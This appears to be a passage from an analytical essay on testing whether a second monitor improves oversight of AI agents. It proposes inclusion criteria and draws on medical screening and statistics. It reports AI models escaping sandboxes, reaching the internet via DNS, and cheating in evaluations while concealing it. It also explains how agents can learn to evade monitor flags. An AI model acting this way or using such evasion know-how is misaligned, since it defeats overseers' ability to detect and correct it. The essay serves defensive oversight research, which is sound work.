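The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn replied that nobody had public data on the strength of Sagan's effects. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed only one assumption, so that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. If e is the effectiveness of each guard and n the number of guards, the whole force has an effectiveness of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

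| Guards | Sagan's model | Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Extra guards soon do harm in Sagan's model, while in Bunn's version they mostly stop helping. Bunn considers his version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. Extra guards could also make each guard more effective, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. At CISAC's *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), Sagan said the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

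In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three problems. Shared causes of failure made security fall as the number of guards rose, and shirking made this worse. Taking more risk did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to shared failures. The simulation's assumptions come mostly from Sagan, so it shows how the problems would interact but not how large they are.

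More evidence comes from road safety, where researchers use the term "risk compensation" for people's tendency to take more risk when they feel protected. For example, drivers followed the car in front more closely when their own car had anti-lock brakes, according to doc.surf's *Risk compensation*. The same article reports that the effect usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without cancelling it.

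There is little evidence that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no evidence that helmets are associated with riskier cycling, three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* argues that one often-cited experiment supporting the idea reached a false conclusion.

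This evidence is a reason not to assume that any new monitor will make people reckless. But cyclists gain little from riding more dangerously, whereas a company can gain a lot from giving its agents harder tasks and more access, and may even install a monitor in order to do so. Taking more risk is then a deliberate choice, and a reasonable one if the monitor reduces the danger enough to offset the added risk.

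### What silence is worth

The company can calculate how much extra risk B would justify. With independent errors, the absence of an alarm changes the chance of harm as follows:

| | Harmful tasks missed, per 100 | Chance that an unflagged task is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0.10% |
| A alone | 30 | 0.03% |
| A and B | 18 | 0.02% |

B reduces missed harmful tasks from 30 to 18 per 100. If the company responds by giving its agents more than 1.67 times as many dangerous tasks (30/18), it will miss more harmful tasks than it did with A alone.

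The margin is much smaller if B mostly duplicates A. If B were only a noisy copy of A, the two monitors together would still miss about 29 of every 100 harmful tasks, and a 5% increase in harmful tasks would cancel the gain from adding B.

B's benefit also depends on how the company responds to what the monitors detect. Suppose it prevents the harm in only half of the harmful tasks it detects. With A alone, 65 of every 100 harmful tasks still do damage (the 30 that A misses and half of the other 70). With both monitors, 59 do. The company could then increase the number of dangerous tasks it takes on by only about 10% before B's benefit disappeared.

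Silence is also less reassuring when the tasks are riskier. If 1% of the tasks that involve administrator passwords are harmful, a task that neither monitor flags still has about a 0.19% chance of being harmful, almost twice the risk of an ordinary task with no monitor. A company that saw few alarms on ordinary tasks and then gave its agents administrator passwords would be relying on evidence from a different kind of work.

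### Monitors as grounds for release decisions

AI developers and the organisations that advise them want test results for monitors to influence decisions about AI systems. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that such results could inform how much monitoring a powerful agent needs for safe use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, recommends making monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe their evaluations as a step towards finding out whether safety cases for very capable models can depend on CoT monitoring. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

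OpenAI has already relied on monitoring in such a decision. In July 2026, it reported that an internal model had got around its sandbox to post a result publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored access "under continued monitoring". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

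This is good evidence of improvement on known failures but much weaker evidence about new ones, because a situation could enter the test only if someone had noticed the misbehaviour. Mowshowitz also objects that better monitoring doesn't remove the model's tendency to break its restrictions, and that OpenAI resumed using the model with this problem unsolved.

OpenAI has also slowed down when it found its safeguards inadequate. Mowshowitz reports that in August it paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger training run while it built new safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists wider monitoring of models' reasoning among the measures guiding its pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused again in September because the upgrades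 had proved insufficient.

The September pause came after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged that attempt, but a later review found others it had missed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the monitoring had missed this attempt too, the lack of an alert would have given OpenAI a reason to continue training.

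Outsiders can't easily judge how strongly silence from these monitors suggests that nothing went wrong. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about monitors that review their internal agents' work afterwards. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Later filters can discard some of these transcripts before they reach a human reviewer, and Anthropic doesn't report how many get through.

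OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have flagged independently. But if employees notice only the 20 most obvious of 100 harmful tasks, a monitor could flag all 20 and miss the other 80. GovAI recommends that companies also publish what share of their agents' output they monitor. Without that figure, a lack of alarms might only mean that no monitor was running.

A low miss rate on synthetic attacks could also create false confidence, as AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) warns.

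### Reporting detections as a lower bound

AISI is more careful in its own reporting. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in tests of hacking skills, where each task has rules about what the tested model may attack. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It presented the results as "lower-bound estimates" because the monitor may have missed some cases.

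AISI's other evidence could not fill the gap. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one run, a model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in them. Since "successfully" here means without AISI catching it, AISI could only report zero cases. The statement describes how thoroughly AISI looked, but it can't establish that no cheating went undetected.

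A company that has confirmed no harmful tasks can still estimate how many it might have missed. If the pipeline detects a share d of harmful tasks, and detections are independent, the chance that it misses all of k harmful tasks is

(1 − d)ᵏ

If the detection rate d is 82%, two harmful tasks would both go undetected only 3% of the time, so the company can be more than 95% confident that there was at most one. By the same 95% standard, there could have been up to five at a detection rate of 40%, and up to 58 at 5%, which might be more realistic for an agent that tries to avoid detection.

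Even these limits are too optimistic if the agent repeats itself, because once it finds a method that neither monitor detects, it can keep using that method without triggering an alarm.

A monitor's silence can also become weaker evidence of safety without anyone noticing. AISI warned in May 2026 that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. If A's detection rate halved to 35%, the number of alarms would barely change, but the chance of harm in a task that A didn't flag would rise from 0.03% to 0.07%.

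### When training rewards silence

Developers could use a monitor's score as a training signal, penalising the agent whenever the monitor flags it. This rewards the agent for avoiding flags, even when it behaves badly.

Suppose the company trains its agent against A's flags. Before training, A detects 70 harmful tasks and misses 30. If training stops 60 of the 70 and leaves the rest unchanged, 40 harmful tasks remain and A detects ten of them. A's detection rate has fallen from 70% to 25%. Correct alarms have fallen by 86% but harmful tasks by only 60%, so anyone judging by the alarms would overestimate how much safer the agent has become.

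Now suppose only 30 of those 60 tasks become harmless, while the other 30 stay harmful in ways A doesn't flag. The company would see the same fall in correct alarms, but A would miss 60 harmful tasks, twice as many as before training.

Guan and colleagues tested a version of this problem by directly rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning during training. Their evaluations detected the resulting loss of monitorability. They also warn that developers could put pressure on the reasoning by accident, or shorten it by penalising length. A developer who never trains on a monitor's score can still cause a milder form of the problem by testing many versions of an agent and releasing the one that triggers the fewest alarms. Some versions will trigger few alarms only because the monitor misses what they do.

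## Testing a monitor's contribution and deciding whether to include it

Monitor B could raise detection, overload the reviewers or make the company careless, and B's own detection rate can't show which. The company has to compare its pipeline with and without B:

1. Write down the present pipeline, including A's threshold, the number of reviews and the response to an alarm. This is the baseline.
2. Choose a rule for combining B with A, and set the threshold on known harmless tasks so that the new pipeline has the same false-alarm rate as the baseline, here 1%.
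3. Run both pipelines on the same harmful and harmless tasks, none of which anyone has used to build, tune or choose a monitor.
4. Count the harmful tasks that only the new pipeline detects and those that only the old one detects.
5. If the gain is large enough, use B for a randomly chosen part of the company's real work and compare the results.

The baseline should be the best pipeline the company could run without B. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows how a weaker comparison can mislead. It paired a hand-written sentence parser with a monitor built on a language model's internal features, and the pair raised an alarm only when both flagged a case. The paper calls the pair strictly better than either monitor alone on its test data, because the pair caught every case without a false alarm. But a rule that needs both flags can catch every case only if each monitor does so alone. The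 parser also had no false alarms, so it was already perfect on these data and the other monitor added nothing.

Holding the false-alarm rate constant matters because a better ranking doesn't always bring more detections at the threshold. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave six weak language-model monitors hints from formal analysis. All six improved in AUROC, by up to 0.21, but the gains at low false-alarm rates were clear for only five. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection rose by up to 19 percentage points for very weak monitors and up to 8 for slightly stronger ones.

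Both pipelines also need scores for the same cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes and language models as monitors for sabotage. In one test, the language models scored only about a quarter of an agent's steps. Some of the other scores were missing because the model refused to answer or its provider blocked the request. The researchers therefore compared the probe with each language model on the steps that the language model had scored, and the probe detected more at a 1% false-alarm rate every time. This compares skill fairly, but a company also has to decide what its pipeline does when a score is missing. If a monitor refuses mostly on steps that involve hacking, a test that leaves those steps out won't show that the monitor fails to cover the steps where the company needs it most.

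Only the tasks on which the pipelines disagree affect the result in step 4. If A's and B's errors are independent and the company uses the best weighted sum of their scores, then under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, out of every 100 harmful tasks, the new pipeline would detect about 12 that A alone misses and miss about two that A alone detects. The company would need about 110 harmful test tasks for an 80% chance of finding this net gain statistically significant. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.3, the net gain would be less than two points, and the company would need more than 1,200 tasks.

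### A trial in which the test result made no difference

Better detection in a test doesn't guarantee better outcomes, and psychologists have run trials that measure outcomes directly. In *The Incremental Validity of the MMPI-2*, Lima, Stanley and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned patients at a clinic to two groups. Therapists could see the results of the MMPI-2, a personality questionnaire, for only one group. The researchers compared how ill the patients were, how much they improved, how many sessions they attended and how many left early. Access to the MMPI-2 results gave no benefit on any of these measures beyond what the clinic's other assessments provided.

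In a 1981 study that Hunsley and Meyer describe, six trainee doctors diagnosed 13 patients and were significantly more accurate when they had results from the same questionnaire, the MMPI. The MMPI may therefore help with diagnosis but not treatment, although the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

Kamphuis, Noordhof and Hopwood (2021), in *When and How Assessment Matters*, suggest several reasons why Lima and colleagues might have found no benefit. It is unclear whether the therapists used the results to change anyone's treatment. The available treatments probably worked about equally well, so switching between them would have made little difference. The therapists also had extensive records already, and the questionnaire could help only when it led to a different conclusion than those records did. Lima and colleagues asked for replications in other settings.

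In a trial of B, the company should log every decision that B changes, because the trial can't show whether B's information was useful if reviewers ignored it. The company should also check beforehand that the response can prevent harm. If it always stops runs too late, even a perfect monitor would make no difference.

Kamphuis and colleagues distinguish between randomising whether an assessment is made and randomising whether it is used. If the company runs B on every task but lets the pipeline use its score on only half of them, any difference between the halves comes from B's information. The company also gets B's scores for the other half, which it can use in later tests. But this design can't measure the drawbacks of running B, such as delays, because they affect both halves.

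Schulte and colleagues gave 90 people with phobias either a standard treatment, a treatment based on an analysis of their own behaviour, or one based on another patient's analysis. The standard treatment worked best, and it made no difference whose analysis the therapists used. The company could similarly show some reviewers B's real flags and others the same number of flags shuffled among the tasks. If both groups do equally well, the reviewers gain nothing from B's information, even if seeing flags makes them more careful. This belongs in a test with known tasks, since a false flag on real work could cause harm.

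### Randomising B in the working pipeline

A trial on the company's real tasks would take a long time to show whether B improves detection. If B covers a random half of the 100,000 tasks, each half contains about 50 harmful ones. With the best combination and independent errors, the trial would yield about 40 detections in the half with B and 35 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the trial would need almost 600 harmful tasks, or nearly 600,000 tasks in all.

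The trial can measure other effects much sooner, including the time reviewers spend on each alarm, the number of harmless tasks the pipeline interrupts, and how often reviewers close an alarm. To test whether reviewers still recognise harm, the company can plant sessions it already knows are harmful. It can't plant many at once, because reviewers who keep finding real problems will pay more attention than usual. Of A's 1,069 alarms, 6.5% are correct. Adding 41 planted sessions would raise that share to 10%, and adding 600 would raise it to 40%.

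Assigning tasks at random may understate B's harm if B tires the reviewers, because a reviewer who dismisses hundreds of its false alarms may also read the sessions without B less carefully. The company could instead switch B on and off by week for each reviewer, in a random order. It should keep every existing safeguard throughout the trial, so that the tasks without B are no less protected than before.

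### How a useless monitor can pass the test

An analyst who enters B into the calculation before A gives B credit for everything the two share. In Hunsley and Meyer's example of two overlapping tests, one test gets credit for 20 percentage points if it enters first, but only 9 if it enters second. Letting software choose the order is worse, because it tends to pick whichever measure happened to do best in that sample. The company already has A, so it should enter A first. It should also test B alone in case B could replace A, and repeat the comparison whenever it improves A.

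Noisy measurements can make B seem to detect something new. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a summer in which hot days increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, giving the two a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a correlation of 0.33 remained, as if ice cream sales themselves helped predict deaths. This false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. More data makes the mistake more likely, because the leftover link is more likely to reach significance in a large sample.

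If A and B are both noisy measures of how suspicious a transcript looks, B will improve the prediction even after the analyst controls for A. The pipeline may really detect more, because combining the scores cancels some noise, but this doesn't show that B covers a kind of harm that A can't detect. The company should also compare a pipeline that runs A twice and averages its scores, since that might bring the same gain.

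The monitor can also influence the labels. Hunsley and Meyer give the example of using an intelligence test to predict teachers' ratings of pupils when the teachers have already seen the results. The company would make this mistake if its reviewers saw B's flag before they decided whether a task was harmful. It would make a similar mistake if it labelled only the tasks that A or B had flagged. If the two monitors' errors were independent, it would then know of 82 harmful tasks instead of 100. A's detection rate would appear to be 85%, B's 49%, and the "either" rule's 100%.

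Even labels from another source can favour one monitor. If a language-model judge labels tasks by reading the agent's reasoning, a CoT monitor that reads the same text will look better than a probe, because the judge and the CoT monitor will make the same mistakes when that reasoning is misleading. Correcting for a judge's known errors removes some of the bias but makes the results less precise. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tested such a correction with a judge that caught 95% of true cases. When the judge also wrongly flagged half of the other cases, a test that used its many labels did no better than a test without them, and sometimes did worse.

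With too few harmful cases, a good result can be luck. Guan and colleagues don't report some of their monitorability results if there are fewer than three positive cases. Even three are too few to rely on, because a monitor that detects all three could plausibly have a true detection rate of only 37%. Repeated runs help with randomness in the agent's behaviour. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), reliably detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. But running the same 20 harmful tasks 36 times doesn't show how the monitor would do on other tasks.

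Testing more monitors makes it more likely that one will appear to help by chance. If a developer tests 20 useless monitors at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming independent tests. Guan and colleagues had a similar problem when they kept every test problem on which a change to the prompt, such as a hint, seemed to have any effect in the expected direction. Some problems had passed only because of lucky samples, so they now use separate samples for selection and scoring. A developer can likewise choose a monitor on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another.

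The test tasks may have wrong labels. Some of OpenAI's published evaluations give an agent a coding task with a supposedly impossible limit on length or running time, so any agent that passes is presumed to have cheated. When outside researchers rebuilt these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a 96-character limit honestly with a correct 93-character program. In one version with time limits, all 14 successful attempts were honest. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score differed by about 17 percentage points depending on which successful attempts the researchers counted as cheating.

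That is more than B could add even if its errors were independent. The company can limit the problem by checking labels by hand, starting with the tasks on which the two pipelines disagree. The checkers shouldn't know which pipeline raised the alarm.

### Net benefit

A test may show that B brings more detections and more false alarms, and the company then needs a way to weigh one against the other. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this purpose called net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it with an importer who subtracts costs in euros from income in dollars, which requires an exchange rate. Here the income is correct alarms and the cost is false ones:

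net benefit = (correct alarms / n) − (false alarms / n) × p / (1 − p)

The number of cases is n, and p is the threshold probability, the lowest chance of harm at which a review is worthwhile. If the company would review up to 100 tasks to find one harmful one, p is 1%. It then treats a missed harmful task as 99 times as bad as a needless review. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 tasks, measured in correct alarms, at three threshold probabilities:

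| Pipeline | p = 0.2% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review of every task | −100 | −909 | −5,158 |
| A alone | 68 | 60 | 17 |
| A alone, with a threshold that detects 82% | 77 | 55 | −57 |
| Either A or B may raise an alarm | 70 | 22 | −231 |
| Both must flag | 28 | 27 | 25 |
| Best weighted sum of A and B | 78 | 70 | 27 |

All the figures for B assume independent errors. The "either" rule detects more harmful tasks than A alone, but at a threshold probability of 1% it is worth only 22 correct alarms, compared with 60 for A. It beats the current version of A only if p is below about 0.24%, and even then lowering A's threshold is better. The weighted sum does best in all three columns, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation between the monitors rises, and disappears at 0.49.

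AUROC can hide this kind of difference. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls the usual accuracy measures "statistical abstractions not directly informative about clinical value". In an example from Vickers and colleagues, dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might turn down a biopsy.

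The calculation can also include the burden of running a test. Vickers and colleagues ask how many people one would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect, and subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. If the company would run a perfect B on at most 50,000 tasks to find one harmful task, running B on 100,000 tasks subtracts the equivalent of two correct alarms. With a correlation of 0.3 between the scores, the best weighted sum adds about two detections, which would barely offset the burden of running B.

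The company has to choose p before looking at the results. Vickers and colleagues warn against the common mistake of finding the range of thresholds in which a test looks good and then choosing one from that range.

They also argue that the option with the highest expected benefit is generally the best choice, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. This argument holds when the estimates are unbiased and switching has no drawbacks, but it is a poor reason to add a monitor that looked best among 20 candidates, or one that would be hard to remove once people relied on it.

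Net benefit also counts a correct alarm as a success even if a tired reviewer dismisses it. In a trial with planted sessions, the company should count a harmful task as caught only if a reviewer recognises it in time to act.

### Ten criteria for including a monitor

The following criteria are a proposal based on the evidence discussed so far, and no standards body has adopted them. They apply in full to a monitor that can raise alarms by itself.

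1. **A named gap.** The developers can name a kind of harm that the present pipeline often misses and explain why the new monitor should detect it.
2. **A gain at the threshold.** The new pipeline detects more harmful tasks within the same false-alarm budget, and gains more than the same money would bring if the developers spent it on the existing monitors.
3. **Different errors on missed cases.** The monitor flags harmful tasks that the pipeline misses clearly more often than harmless tasks that the pipeline leaves alone.
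4. **A fixed combining rule.** The developers write down the rule and its weights before the final test, and nobody adjusts them case by case.
5. **Review capacity.** Reviewers have time for the extra alarms without spending less on the others.
6. **Tested effects on reviewers.** Reviewers who work with the monitor recognise at least as much harm as those who work without it.
7. **Limits on overrides.** The monitor can cancel another monitor's alarm only on the basis of a fact that the agent can't change, such as a system owner's record of permissions.
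8. **Tolerable intervention costs.** The harm that the monitor's interventions prevent outweighs the harmless work they spoil.
9. **No relaxed safeguards.** The company doesn't give agents more access or reduce other checks because of the new monitor. If it wants to do so, it tests that change as a new pipeline.
10. **A date for retesting.** The monitor's approval expires after six months at most, and earlier if the agent or another monitor changes substantially.

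*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows why the first and third criteria are needed. It tested five CoT monitors with different models or prompts. When something influenced an agent's answer only implicitly, the best single monitor detected 23% of cases in one setting and 20% in another. Raising an alarm whenever any of the five flagged a case increased this to only 27% and 21%. With explicit influences, the same rule detected 88% and 62%. A developer who wants to detect implicit influences should therefore look for a different kind of signal before adding a sixth CoT monitor.

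How to combine the monitors depends on which errors the new one is meant to fix. According to *From Correlation to Cause*, letting either monitor raise an alarm helps when they miss different cases, while requiring both helps when they have different false alarms. If the new monitor is meant to reduce missed harm, requiring both monitors to flag a task can't achieve that unless the thresholds also change.

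The six-month limit is based on judgment rather than calculation. A shorter limit would require more tests, and a longer one could leave a monitor in use through several generations of agents.

### From alarm to removal

A monitor that fails some of the criteria can still be useful in a smaller role:

| Role | What the monitor can do | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Start a review or an intervention by itself | All ten criteria |
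| Ranking aid | Change which tasks fill a fixed number of reviews | More harmful tasks found in the same number of reviews, with a fixed rule |
| Audit sampling | Help choose a small number of unflagged tasks for extra review | Different errors on cases the pipeline misses |
| Logging only | Store scores for later tests and investigations | A plausible gap to fill and a low running cost |
| Removal | Nothing | No new information, or costs that exceed its value |

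The criteria on relaxed safeguards and retesting apply to every monitor that stays. A ranking aid doesn't need more review capacity, because the number of reviews is fixed, but it can push harmful tasks out of the queue, so the company has to count those as well as the harmful tasks it brings in. Reviewers shouldn't see the score of a monitor in any of the smaller roles unless the company has tested how seeing it affects them.

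Audit sampling suits weak monitors because the number of extra reviews stays small whatever their false-alarm rate. Suppose that out of every 100,000 tasks, the company audits 200 that A doesn't flag. If it picks them at random, it will find a harmful task about once every 16 batches on average. If it picks them from the tasks that B flags, and B's errors are independent of A's, it will find one about once every two batches. At ten minutes each, the 200 audits take about 33 hours.

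These audits also supply real examples of harm that A misses, which the company needs for its next test. But it shouldn't use B to choose every task it audits, because it would then learn nothing about harm that neither monitor flags. It could audit 150 tasks that B flagged and 50 chosen at random from those that neither monitor flagged.

Kamphuis and colleagues suggest reserving extensive psychological assessment for patients whose regular treatment isn't working. Similarly, a company could run an expensive weak monitor only after an incident or on types of tasks where its usual monitors have done badly.

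### The verdict on monitor B

B shouldn't raise alarms by itself across all the company's tasks. Even if the two monitors' errors are independent, lowering A's threshold could match B's 12 extra detections with about a third as many extra false alarms. Reviewing the alarms that only B raised would take more than 800 hours. B therefore fails the criterion on the gain at the threshold, and it also fails the one on review capacity unless the company hires more reviewers. Correlated errors would make these results worse.

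B could still be useful for ranking or audits, depending on how its errors overlap with A's. The company should first run B in logging-only mode, with its scores hidden from reviewers, and test both monitors on 100 new harmful tasks. A will miss about 30 of them. B will flag one or two of those 30 if it is a noisy copy of A, and about 12 if its errors are independent of A's. A copy would be very unlikely to flag five or more, so 100 tasks are enough to distinguish these two extremes.

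If B flags fewer than five, the company should remove it, unless it detects a kind of harm that the test tasks barely covered. If B flags five or more, the company can use it to help choose which tasks to audit. The test tasks have to resemble the harm the company fears, including attempts to avoid detection, or the result will be weak evidence of how B performs in real use.

B has to supply a full score to help rank tasks, because a bare flag wouldn't change which 1,069 tasks the reviewers see. If the monitors' errors are independent, giving B a weight of 0.49 would let reviewers see 80 harmful tasks, compared with 70 without B. If the errors have a correlation of 0.49, they would see only about 64. With a weight of 0.2, they would see about 77 harmful tasks if the errors are independent, 72 at a correlation of 0.3 and 69 at 0.49. The company should use the lower weight until it has enough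 harmful cases to estimate the correlation well, because that keeps most of the possible gain and risks only about one detection.

Giving B an alarm role may make sense for a narrow group of tasks where harm is more common, such as those involving administrator passwords, because each extra detection there comes with far fewer false alarms. B would still have to pass the other criteria on those tasks, where its error rates might differ from its usual ones.

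### Comparison with medical screening

Medicine has official criteria for a similar decision, whether to introduce a screening programme. Screening tests many people who mostly don't have the disease, just as monitors check mostly harmless tasks. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) argues that screening therefore needs stronger evidence than many other medical measures, and that a promising test alone isn't enough.

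Most of the ten criteria proposed here overlap with the 20 in the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*. Those criteria require an agreed cut-off, a policy for following up positive results, enough staff before the programme starts, and a plan for monitoring its quality. The benefits must outweigh the harms, which include false positives and false reassurance. The committee also reviews its recommendations regularly.

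Unlike the ten criteria, the medical criteria require high-quality randomised trials showing that a programme reduces deaths or illness. A randomised trial of harm prevented would take the company almost 600,000 tasks just to measure detection, and developers might replace the agent before it ended. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* allow somewhat different evidence for high-risk groups when randomised trials may not be feasible or ethical, but still call for trials when they are feasible. By the same standard, the company should randomise B's use where practical to measure its effects on reviewers and interruptions, and rely on planted and simulated cases for rare harms.

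Two of the medical criteria concern the programme as a whole and have no counterpart among the ten. The first is that cost-effective ways of preventing the disease should already be in place as far as practicable. For the company, this could mean taking the administrator's password away from agents that don't need it before adding a monitor to detect its misuse. The second is that an effective treatment must exist for the cases the programme finds. If the company can't stop a run before the damage is done, it should fix that before adding more detection.

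Another medical criterion is that decision-makers should expect public pressure to make a test more sensitive or offer it to more people, and should justify their decisions scientifically. A company will face similar pressure after an incident that its monitors missed, when adding another monitor is the easiest way to show that it has responded.

Monitoring needs more frequent retesting than cancer screening does, because training can teach an agent to avoid whatever a monitor flags, while a tumour doesn't learn what a radiologist looks for. A monitor that met all ten criteria with one version of an agent may fail them with the next.
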